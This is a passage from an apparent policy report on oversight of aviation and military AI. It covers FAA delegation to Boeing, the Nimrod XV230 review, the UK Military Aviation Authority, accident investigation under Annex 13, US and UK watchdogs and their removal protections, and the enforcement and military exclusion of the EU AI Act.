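The third and fourth changes address the MCAS case almost directly. Boeing would now have to disclose such a system regardless of its name, and the FAA would have to ask whether four seconds was a realistic pilot response time.

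The delegates still work for the manufacturer, however. An expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, since managers could still affect delegates' pay and lay-off rankings. Congress also softened the Act, which barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. The MAX does not have one, and when the deadline arrived, Congress exempted its remaining versions on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

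### Delegation since July 2026

After the crashes, the FAA took away a different power, Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates. Each certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. Boeing lost this authority for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production quality problems, for the 787 in 2022. According to the FAA (2026), Boeing regained it for some aircraft in September 2025, when the two began issuing certificates in alternate weeks, and for all MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July 2026. The agency says that its inspections and Boeing's produced comparable findings and that it will continue its audits and inspections.

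Alternating weeks is a good test, much better than the previous approach. In August 2023 the FAA tried to restore Boeing's authority without objective criteria and, for the 787, on the basis of only three inspections, according to the transport department's inspector general, as summarised by View from the Wing. The following January a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the FAA dropped the plan.

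Even if each side in the test signed off 200 aircraft and neither missed a serious defect, by the rule of 3/n that would show only that each misses one on fewer than about 1.5% of aircraft, and the defects that matter may be much rarer. Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA would compare their results with its own. The certificates could not have stopped MCAS, because it was part of the approved design. The July 2026 decision is therefore mild evidence that Boeing builds aircraft properly again, and no evidence about how it would assess a new automatic system. Boeing's delegated unit has had its authority over designs renewed until 2028.

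### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had touched an exposed hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire protection, as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains. The defence secretary asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and he published his review in October 2009.

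To find such hazards, the ministry had commissioned a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that a system is safe enough to use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote it, and the research company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. According to The Independent, the review found that the company "deliberately did not disclose to its customer the scale of the hazard". Haddon-Cave also found that the ministry bore substantial responsibility, that its safety system was not fit for purpose, and that it had let business priorities get in the way of airworthiness.

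In the speech *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) called the fire "an accident waiting to happen" whose deeper causes were organisational and managerial. Nobody involved with the safety case gained anything from finding a problem. The manufacturer, BAE, wanted to finish the contract, the ministry's project team wanted a completed document, and the adviser, QinetiQ, was also a contractor. QinetiQ was formally independent of BAE, but the review criticised it too, so the case is another example of formal independence that did little in practice.

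### A regulator inside the ministry

Haddon-Cave's main remedy was an authority for military airworthiness under a three-star officer, the rank of an air marshal. The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to Toy (2014), who was then head of regulation and certification at the new Military Aviation Authority (MAA). The MAA started work in April 2010. It writes the safety rules for British military flying, certifies new and modified types of aircraft, approves the companies that design and maintain them, and audits squadrons and project teams. It can withhold a certificate or withdraw a company's approval.

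The reform also made named commanders, called duty holders, personally answerable for the risk to life in the flying under their command. They must stop the flying if the risk becomes unacceptable. The regulator checks how duty holders manage the risk but does not make the decision for them. A project manager worried about a budget can therefore no longer settle a safety question quietly, because a duty holder has to accept the risk.

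One of the four rejected recommendations would have made the MAA responsible for releasing aircraft into service, which the armed services still do themselves. This means the organisation that wants the aircraft also gives the final approval. But a regulator that released aircraft would have to audit its own decisions, so the government's choice is defensible as long as the MAA can refuse the certificate required before release.

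Since 2015 the MAA has belonged to the Defence Safety Authority, together with the regulators for ships, land systems, explosives and nuclear work. The authority's director general is a three-star officer who holds a charter from the defence secretary and sits outside the chain of command of the army, navy and RAF. This gives the MAA more distance from operators and buyers than the Pentagon's responsible AI staff have from theirs. But the MAA is still part of the ministry, and no statute protects it. A defence secretary could rewrite the charter, and many MAA staff are serving officers whose next post may be in a unit they have just audited.

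It is unclear whether the MAA has made any rules specifically for AI. Its ordinary rules apply to an aircraft whatever software it carries, so a company putting a neural network in a military cockpit would face much the same evidence problem as a civil applicant. The ministry's JSP 936 directive, with its ethical risk assessments, would also apply.

A larger gap is that the MAA's rules only protect people from flying accidents. The MAA is a fairly strong regulator, but Britain has no equivalent for targeting errors made by military AI. If a drone falls on a village because its network misjudged its height, that is clearly an air safety matter. But a drone can be airworthy and still have a network that marks a farm truck as a rocket launcher. Checks on targeting errors come from the weapons review and JSP 936, in which the team running the project makes the first assessment.

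### Annex 13 and the accident investigator

A regulator that is independent of operators can still make mistakes, and it is poorly suited to identifying them itself. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive to pilots that did not mention MCAS. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if MCAS was not fixed, yet the aircraft kept flying. After the second crash, China, the EU and Canada grounded it before the FAA did.

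Civil aviation deals with this by giving investigation to a different body. The rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation:

- Each state must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere.
- The only purpose is to prevent accidents. Investigators do not apportion blame or liability, and any legal proceedings must be separate.
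- The state where the accident happened leads the inquiry, and the states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may send representatives.
- The investigators publish a final report, if possible within a year.
- An authority that receives a safety recommendation from another state must reply within 90 days, and say what it will do or why it will do nothing.

The rule on blame exists because people talk more freely when their words will not be used to convict them. Investigators must also protect witness statements and cockpit recordings, unless the competent authority decides that disclosure matters more than the harm to future inquiries. The duty to reply puts any refusal and its reasons on record, but does not require anyone to accept a recommendation. The British defence ethics panel and the French committee have no right to a reply, though their ministries could easily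 grant them one.

In the United States the investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which had no part in certifying the MAX. In September 2019 the NTSB called on the FAA to improve flight testing of systems like MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). The board's independence has limits, since the president appoints its members and has recently dismissed members of several independent boards.

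Annex 13 does not guarantee a neutral report either. The Ethiopian investigators worked for the transport ministry, and the government owned the airline. Their final report, published in 2022, attributed the crash to Boeing's design. The NTSB and its French counterpart issued comments arguing that the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Readers could compare the two positions because the rules gave states with opposing interests a place in the inquiry.

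### Could this work for military AI?

The Chicago Convention does not cover military aircraft, so armed forces have made their own arrangements. In Britain the Defence Accident Investigation Branch examines accidents, and for serious ones the director general of the Defence Safety Authority convenes a Service Inquiry. The inquiry looks for causes and does not assign blame, and the ministry publishes many of the reports with passages removed. But the branch and the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) have the same director general. If investigators criticised the MAA for certifying a faulty aircraft, their findings would go to the person responsible for the MAA. The Nimrod case, by contrast, was reviewed by an outside barrister.

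The US Air Force runs two investigations after a serious accident. A safety board takes statements in confidence and writes a report that stays inside the military, while a separate accident board collects its own evidence and reports to the families and the public. Under Annex 13, by contrast, the no-blame report is the public one. The Air Force model may be more realistic for military AI, because a strike on the wrong target may be a crime, and a state can't replace a criminal investigation with a confidential safety investigation. An operator could still tell a safety board why he had stopped checking the software's suggestions, without that statement going to a prosecutor.

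Britain has already held roughly the right kind of inquiry. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down an RAF Tornado and killed both crew members. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that the battery's training, its lack of contact with the wider network and the Tornado's identification equipment all contributed. These findings concerned an ally's secret weapon and were published the next year, soon after a war, without apparent serious harm to either country.

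Secrecy is therefore less of an obstacle to publishing than ministries tend to suggest. Suppose an inquiry finds that a targeting program confuses farm trucks with rocket launchers in low winter light. Publishing this would show an enemy which vehicles to use and in what conditions. But the inquiry might also find that the ministry had tested the program for one region and used it in another, that nobody had ordered new tests, and that operators had twenty seconds per target. These findings would not help an enemy much, and they are the ones other project teams most need. Haddon-Cave's most important conclusions were of the same kind. The technical part could go to readers with security clearance, though the public would then have to trust that it supported the rest. Including an investigator from an allied state, with the right to publish a dissent, would make it easier for the public to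 trust the report.

Starting an inquiry is harder, because a mistaken strike is easier to overlook than a crash. The Nimrod and the Tornado both had British crews, whose families could press ministers and attend an inquest. Survivors and relatives of people killed in a mistaken strike abroad usually can't do either. Applying Annex 13 would let the state where the deaths occurred lead the investigation, which an army at war is unlikely to accept. An investigator for military AI would need the power to open a case itself, for example when an aid agency's report contradicts the strike record or when later footage does not match what the software had identified.

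An investigating body would also need records to examine. Airliners carry flight recorders because regulators require them. The equivalent for targeting software would be a log of the sensor data, the program's suggestion and its confidence level, and the time the operator took to respond. The ministry would also have to keep a copy of every version it had used, or the investigators might test a newer program than the one that chose the target.

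## Scrutiny of military AI from outside the ministry

No armed force seems to have a standing investigator for mistaken strikes that involve AI. Outsiders who want to know what went wrong rely on bodies with much broader responsibilities: parliamentary committees, state auditors, inspectors general and intelligence watchdogs. Most cannot block a weapon, and their main power is to ask questions. How effective that is depends on who appointed them, whether they can read classified documents and whether a ministry can refuse to answer.

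| Body | Who appoints its members or head | Does it see secret material? | Can it compel an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British select committees | The House of Commons or Lords, largely from party nominations | Rarely | It can call witnesses, but ministers decide what officials disclose |
| Intelligence and Security Committee (UK) | Parliament, from the prime minister's nominees | Yes | Yes, unless a minister vetoes disclosure |
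| US armed services committees | The House and Senate, from party lists | Yes | By subpoena, if a majority agrees |
| National Audit Office (UK) | The Crown, after a vote of the Commons | Yes | It has a legal right to documents |
| Government Accountability Office (US) | The president, with the Senate's consent | Yes, with limits on intelligence | It can sue for most documents |
| Pentagon inspector general | The president, with the Senate's consent | Yes | Mostly, but the defense secretary can stop an inquiry |
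| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (US) | The president, with the Senate's consent | Yes | It can complain to the head of an agency |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (UK) | The prime minister, on the advice of senior judges and a minister | Yes | Yes, and the commissioner's judges can refuse a warrant |

The auditors are the hardest to dismiss. The US president can't remove the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and the British government can't remove the head of the National Audit Office without a vote of both Houses of Parliament. But their powers are narrow. The National Audit Office may not question the merits of a policy, so it could examine whether the ministry tested a targeting program properly but not whether Britain should use one. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the head of the GAO may not exercise executive power, because Congress can remove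 him. The GAO could therefore report in October 2026 that the Pentagon had left much of its responsible AI plan unfinished, but it could not order the Pentagon to finish it.

### The House of Lords inquiry

The House of Lords, Britain's unelected chamber, ran the country's main parliamentary inquiry into autonomous weapons. In January 2023 it set up the AI in Weapon Systems Committee solely for this inquiry. According to Drone Wars UK, the committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions. The group complained that all the members came from the political and military establishment. They did include a former defence secretary and a former head of the armed forces, but people who have run a ministry also tend to know which questions its officials would rather avoid.

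House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of the 7 September session with ministers, illustrates what public questioning can achieve. Baroness Doocey asked how the pay of the ministry's AI specialists compared with the private sector. After two vague replies, Paul Lincoln, the second permanent secretary, conceded that for some jobs the ministry might pay half the private-sector rate or less. She then asked how many key people had left in the past three years. He had no figures and offered to write to the committee. Pay and staff losses matter for oversight because a ministry short of specialists will struggle to check what its suppliers sell it.

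Lincoln also said that a new purchasing process had cut the average time to sign a contract from about 240 days to 120. The inquiry ran from 1 February to 23 November, almost 300 days, which was long enough for the ministry to sign two such contracts in succession. A committee working at that speed can influence the rules for buying AI but will usually finish too late to influence individual purchases.

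The committee published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023. It asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, to keep human control at every stage of a weapon's life, and to lead international efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command. UK Parliament's notice of the report, *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, lists a larger role for Parliament in decisions on autonomous weapons among the main conclusions.

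The government replied to the report's 36 conclusions and recommendations on 21 February 2024, nearly twelve weeks later, though by convention a government has about two months. Ministers declined to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, arguing that it could soon be out of date. This is a reasonable worry for engineers, but the lack of a definition makes scrutiny harder, because a member of parliament can't ask how many autonomous weapons Britain has approved if the ministry has no way to decide which weapons count. The American directive has many loopholes, but its definition at least allows Congress to demand a yearly report.

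The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024. The motion was only to "take note" of it (Hansard, 2024), which is the usual form and commits the government to nothing. An election that July replaced the ministers who had written the response. The Lords had appointed the committee for one inquiry, so it no longer existed, and no member had the job of asking the new government what it would do. Another Lords committee can follow up old inquiries, but it is unclear whether it has followed up this one.

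The inquiry's clearest result is the publication of the ethics panel's minutes. In November 2024 the ministry also published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, although it had begun work on the directive before the report came out. Parliament has not gained the larger role that the committee wanted. The Commons Defence Committee reported on military AI in January 2025, but mostly on skills and industry. In June 2025 the government's Strategic Defence Review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Software of this kind could shape many strikes, and ministers can use it without parliamentary approval.

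### Congress and the Pentagon

The armed services committees in Congress can read classified papers and write the annual defence law, but they still have trouble getting answers. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) released two letters in which its Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, and its senior Democrat, Jack Reed, asked Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, for the orders behind American operations against drug cartels. Earlier defence laws required the Pentagon to share such orders. Reed complained in *Reed Statement on Congressional Investigation of Trump's Boat Strike Campaign* (Office of Senator Jack Reed) that the committee had been refused basic documents and had learned from the press that two people survived the initial strike on 2 September.

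Congress then used the defence law for fiscal year 2026 to withhold a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over material including unedited video of the strikes. The strikes had no known connection with AI, but Congress could withhold money in the same way to obtain test results for a targeting program.

Senators in the minority can't issue subpoenas or withhold funding, so they write letters. MeriTalk's *Warren Seeks AI Contract Details From Pentagon, Tech Firms* describes letters that Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sent on 6 July 2026 to Hegseth and the heads of seven companies. She asked what limits applied to the AI the companies were supplying for classified networks. According to Warren, the Pentagon had told Congress only that the contracts allowed "lawful operational use". The contract terms may determine whether the Pentagon can test a supplier's model and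 whether anyone keeps a record of its output.

Another letter concerned a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional statements, reports that 25 senators asked for the Pentagon's investigation report 135 days after the strike. Investigators had reportedly finished it in April, and senior officials were still reviewing it. The department under investigation controls the report's publication, whereas in civil aviation an independent authority would.

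### The senators' letter of September 2026

In September Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on three Senate panels covering defence and intelligence, wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Some accounts date the letter to 21 September, but CNN had a copy by the 20th, according to *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

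They raised two reported failures. One was the Minab strike, which killed almost 200 children and adults according to Report. Press accounts said an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated map data. The other was an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) write in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report falsely claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military called off an operation to intercept the ship.

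The senators wanted inspectors general to investigate both cases and find out whether there were other, undisclosed ones. They also asked for more openness about the results and "unrestricted access" for the investigators. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. That is the best reason for an investigation, because an outsider can't tell from press reports whether software chose the wrong building or people gave it old data and then ignored a warning.

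An inspector general audits and investigates a department from within and reports to both its head and Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general can see classified records and subpoena companies. But the defense secretary may stop an inquiry into sensitive operations or intelligence if he decides that national security requires it, and the inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days. Only Hegseth could therefore guarantee the access that the senators wanted, and they blamed his policy of rapid adoption.

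An inspector general can sometimes reach a conclusion without much cooperation. When the Pentagon's inspector general examined Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to share details of a coming attack, Hegseth refused an interview and would not hand over his phone, according to press accounts summarised in LaFond's *Signalgate Report Heads to Congress*. In *Reed Statement on DoD Inspector General Report*, Senator Jack Reed says the findings still confirmed a breach of military regulations. Investigators could look at messages that other people had kept. In a case about targeting software, however, the department might hold the only copy of the logs, if it kept any.

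The Pentagon inspector general's position is also less secure than it was. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed inspectors general across the government, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general, because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again.

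The letter does not seem to have led to any law by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether either inspector general has opened an inquiry. The closest bill is S. 5601, which the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 29 September. It would require large AI contractors to report acute national security risks to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and the secretary to tell the armed services committees within seven days, according to the Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill deals with spying, theft and tampering at AI companies, so a program that works as the supplier intended but picks the wrong building as a target would probably not count as an incident.

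### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The United States also has a watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, that in principle examines secret programmes before they cause a scandal. It checks whether counterterrorism measures take enough account of privacy and civil liberties. Its five part-time or full-time members serve six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Congress created the board in 2004 after a recommendation by the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, and made it an independent agency in 2007.

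The board can read classified documents, question officials, and complain to an agency's head if the agency withholds something. It may also ask the attorney general to issue a subpoena to a company. It can't order an agency to change a programme, so its influence comes from its reports, most famously those on the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' call records and on the surveillance of foreigners under a law known as Section 702.

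In an April 2024 article for the website Just Security, Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice and Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union praised this record but thought the board far too small to supervise AI. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, one of them listed as a technologist. Its budget was $12.3 million, or about seven cents for every $1,000 of the roughly $175 billion the country spent on counterterrorism in 2018. Of the board's members, only the chair worked full time. Since its creation, the board had produced eight public reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-up assessments, and vacancies had often left it without a quorum.

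The board then lost its quorum again. On 21 January 2025 two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, received emails asking them to resign within two days. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports that they did not, and that the administration then dismissed them. It also removed Sharon Bradford Franklin, the third Democrat. That left one Republican on a board that needs three members to do its formal work, so the removals stopped that work without anyone abolishing the board or refusing it documents.

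### Can a president dismiss a watchdog?

LeBlanc and Felten sued over their dismissals. The statute sets six-year terms but doesn't mention dismissal, so the courts had to decide whether Congress meant to protect members from it. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton found the dismissals unlawful and ordered reinstatement. According to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), he reasoned that a nonpartisan, expert board makes little sense if a president can dismiss its members at will.

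In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), a panel of D.C. Circuit appeal judges suspended his order on 1 July. The judges wrote that Congress must use very clear language to limit a president's power to remove officials. Courts sometimes read such a limit into a silent statute, but only for bodies that decide cases, and this board only analyses and advises. The judges also thought that forcing a president to work with officials he had removed would do more harm than keeping two members out while the case continued.

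The Supreme Court then changed the law for independent agencies generally. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, it upheld the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The commission's statute allowed dismissal only for causes such as neglect of duty, and the court held that this limit was unconstitutional. It overruled a 1935 precedent on which more than two dozen agencies had relied. On 19 October it declined to hear a similar case about the National Labor Relations Board, leaving that dismissal in place, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026). The court preserved the Federal Reserve's protection, citing the central bank's special history.

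The ruling may leave one narrow exception, allowing Congress to protect members of an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", as the opinion is quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). A board that only writes reports might qualify. LeBlanc and Felten would still have to show that Congress meant to protect them. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that their lawyer told the appeal court in November that it did. The argument relies on Congress's 2007 decision to move the board out of the president's own office and delete the clause under which members served at the president's pleasure. The appeal court does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026.

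If that argument succeeds, a president could dismiss any official who can refuse a weapon, while those who can only criticise might keep their jobs. The National Transportation Safety Board may have a similar claim to protection, since it can only recommend changes and its statute limits dismissal. The ruling makes it much harder to create an independent body in the United States that can stop a military system.

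### An authority for national-security AI

In 2024 the White House budget office issued rules on the federal government's use of AI, which required agencies to manage risks and to tell people when AI had affected decisions about them. The rules exempted national security systems, from domestic intelligence programmes to autonomous weapons. To close this gap, the lawyers Patel and Toomey, writing before the dismissals, proposed that Congress either enlarge the privacy board or create a new authority to oversee all AI in those systems.

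The authority would have the same access to classified papers as the privacy board, plus explicit rights to information about training data, tests and models. Each agency would name a senior official to tell the authority about every existing or proposed system. The authority's members would all work full time, some would know machine learning, and it could pay technical staff more than normal civil service salaries. It would advise on systems before launch, keep reviewing them as they were updated, and try to get its reports declassified. If a system's risks outweighed the need for it, the authority could recommend that the agency stop using it.

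The duty to notify is the most valuable part of the proposal. CDAO officials in the Pentagon could only estimate how many AI projects their own department had, and a watchdog can't ask about a program it has never heard of. But the proposal fits surveillance better than combat. The authority would weigh a system's effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, but not the threat to life from a mistaken strike abroad. Patel and Toomey also acknowledge that the privacy board has concentrated on people in the United States. For the authority to examine weapons properly, Congress would have to add harm to civilians abroad to its mandate.

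The proposal would keep the six-year terms, but those did not protect the privacy board's members from dismissal. Congress could now write an explicit limit on dismissal into the law and hope that courts accept it for a body that only makes recommendations.

### Secrecy, speed and command

Armed forces could object that outsiders will leak secrets, slow them down in war and blur the responsibility of commanders. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who already provides an outside check on secret operations, has had to answer all three objections.

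Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can sign a warrant letting an agency intercept someone's calls or hack their phone. Before the warrant takes effect, a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, reviews the minister's reasons and decides whether the measure is necessary and proportionate. If the judge refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the judicial commissioners, to reconsider, but can't go ahead without approval. These rules cover some military work, since the Chief of Defence Intelligence can apply for hacking warrants. The prime minister appoints the commissioners for three-year terms, and normally only a vote of both Houses can remove them early.

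Secrecy is the weakest of the three objections. Judges in Britain routinely read papers that most ministers never see, and according to Patel and Toomey, the American privacy board has not reported any trouble over access. A stronger version is that a complete list of a country's military AI systems would be valuable to foreign spies, which is a reason to divide up the list and guard it well. Secrecy is a bigger problem for the watchdog itself, because the public can't judge the quality of its questions. A member of the privacy board criticised the board for not trying to declassify its report on XKeyscore, a surveillance program. The British commissioner publishes yearly figures on warrants, including refusals, which is more than most states publish about their weapons reviews.

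Speed is a more serious objection. Suppose the proposed authority had 25 staff, as the privacy board did, and a team of four needed three months per review. Six teams would complete 24 reviews a year and would need almost 16 years to cover the Pentagon's 378 known uses of AI, so the authority would have to choose the riskiest. It wouldn't delay any of them, though, because it could only make recommendations. A body that had to approve each system first could cause real delay, which might be limited by a procedure like Britain's for urgent warrants. These take effect immediately, but a judge must review them within three working days, and they lapse if the judge refuses. A phone tap can be stopped at that point, but a strike may already have killed someone.

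Command responsibility is a strong argument against letting outsiders approve individual strikes. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the commander knows at the time about the target and the people nearby. A judge in London would know less, and the commander could later blame the judge. The argument is much weaker against letting outsiders review a type of use. A minister could authorise a targeting program within tested limits, like those that lawyers could set in a weapons review, and require operators to spend a minimum time checking each suggestion. A commissioner could then review whether the evidence supported those limits. The minister would still answer for the policy and the commander for each attack. A time limit on the authorisation, like the six months that British surveillance warrants normally last, would also force somebody to review the program again after the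 software had changed.

Judges know little about neural networks, so they would need engineers to advise them. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner has a technology advisory panel for this purpose. Judges reviewing a minister's decision also tend to defer to the minister on military need. A commissioner who approved every request would give the program unearned respectability.

France strengthens one advisory body without giving it a veto. A commission of parliamentarians, judges and a technical expert gives the prime minister an opinion on each request for surveillance. Since 2021, if the prime minister overrides a negative opinion, the Conseil d'État must rule within 24 hours, and except in urgent cases the surveillance can't begin until it has ruled. The defence ethics committee's opinions have no such backing, and only one deputy asked about AI at its president's hearing in December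 2025. A similar rule could require the minister to explain a rejected opinion to a few deputies with security clearance.

After *Slaughter*, the United States could not easily copy the British commissioner by appointing officials whom the president can't dismiss. But it already has a court that works in secret, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose members are federal judges with life tenure chosen by the chief justice. Under Section 702, the court conducts a yearly review of the government's procedures for selecting surveillance targets, but it does not approve each target. A court could in theory review the rules for targeting software in the same way. However, American courts have generally been unwilling to judge how a president fights a war, and Congress would have to pass a law allowing such review over the president's likely objections.

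## How these bodies compare with general AI governance

The outside bodies that examine military AI mostly ask questions, whereas the officials who enforce the European Union's AI Act can search a company's offices and fine it. The Act, a general AI law in force since August 2024, excludes military systems and leaves most of aviation to the aviation authorities, so those powers do not cover a targeting program or an airliner's cockpit. Britain and the United States have no general AI law and rely on existing regulators, advisers and internal policies to govern civil AI.

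### Who enforces the AI Act

The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers of those systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep documents and logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The systems must also be accurate, robust and secure.

Most enforcement is national. Each member state must name a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the laboratories that assess some products before sale. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 70* (AI Act Service Desk) requires these authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias". States must give them enough money and permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, and must report to the Commission on both every two years.

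This article would probably not score highly on Gilardi's index of formal independence. It does not set a term of office for an authority's head, restrict who can dismiss that person, or specify whether a minister may overturn a decision. Each state settles these matters in its own law, so a strong regulator and a small section of a ministry might both qualify. Critics could still cite the article against a government that put pressure on its regulator, whereas the defence ethics committees have no comparable provision.

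Many states were slow to set up their authorities, whose contact details they had to publish by 2 August 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists late appointments among the reasons the Act fell behind schedule. Legislators cited late appointments and missing technical standards when they postponed the Act's high-risk requirements through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

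The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. It also supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials may enter a company's premises, copy or seal records, and order the company to explain its system. If the company does not comply, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The office must publish its decisions with the company's name and any penalty. But it has no such powers over AI systems in products covered by EU safety law, including drones, even if the manufacturer also built the underlying model.

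A third body, the AI Board, has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and helps states apply the Act in the same way, but cannot issue binding orders. When states report that their authorities are short of staff, the Board may discuss the shortage and make recommendations.

The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches it is €15 million or 3%, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of €60 million. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Each state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a government can exempt its own departments.

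### What the Act leaves out

Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The Omnibus changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but left this exclusion as it was.

*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives two reasons for excluding military, defence and national security uses. National security is the sole responsibility of member states under the EU treaties, and international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The first reason concerns who may legislate, and states are unlikely to give up that power. The second is weaker because international law provides rules for weapons but hardly any supervision, so the exclusion leaves each state to supervise itself.

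National security is also hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. An intelligence service that flies a camera drone over a demonstration to look for a terrorist suspect could claim the exemption, but a police force doing the same thing probably couldn't. A post on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, points out this difficulty and argues that the exemption fits badly with earlier EU case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU privacy law can apply even when a state makes telecoms companies pass data to its intelligence agencies.

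Aviation is excluded less completely. The Act lists product laws in two sections of Annex I. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Hardly any of the Act applies to products covered by Section B, which include cars, trains and drones. Under the Omnibus, the parts that still apply to them are mainly the article that classifies systems as high-risk, a new article on testing, and the articles that amend each sector's own laws.

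Crewed aircraft are not on either list. The annex's entry for the EU's civil aviation regulation, reproduced in a guide to the Act by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers only unmanned aircraft, their engines and parts, and the equipment that controls them remotely. The Act affects airliners by amending the aviation regulation. When the Commission writes rules under that regulation for AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account.

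The Omnibus attached this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, so it now also covers rules on pilots, flight operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. Legislators called this a technical correction and specified that the existing authorities and procedures stay in place. EASA, which is drafting the AI rules, therefore keeps its role, and the AI Office has no authority over EASA's certificates.

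Taking a requirement into account is a much weaker duty than applying it. The explainer *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* compares the aviation change with a larger one for machinery, which moved from Section A to Section B. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, along with duties on quality management, logs, post-sale monitoring and serious incident reports, and the protection must be consistent with the AI Act's. The aviation duty has no deadline and covers only the core requirements. The Commission could consider one of them and decide that it does not suit aircraft.

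The Act's weak wording seems to have done little harm so far, since EASA's draft specifications on training data are far more detailed than the Act. It would matter more if EASA lost interest in AI or came under pressure to relax its draft, because the Act would give outsiders little basis for objecting.

### A drone with civil and military buyers

Suppose a company sells a small drone with two neural networks. One steers it around obstacles, and the other marks people and vehicles on the operator's screen. An electricity company buys the drone to inspect power lines, a police force to watch crowds, and an army to find enemy vehicles.

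Under the Omnibus, AI that serves only convenience or automation is not a safety component, but any AI whose failure would endanger people is one. The drone's obstacle network is therefore a safety component, even if the maker advertises it as a convenience, because its failure could send the drone into a line worker's face. If the drone also needs an outside assessment before sale, the network is high-risk. But the drone is in Section B, so the Act's requirements do not apply to it directly and have to come through aviation law.

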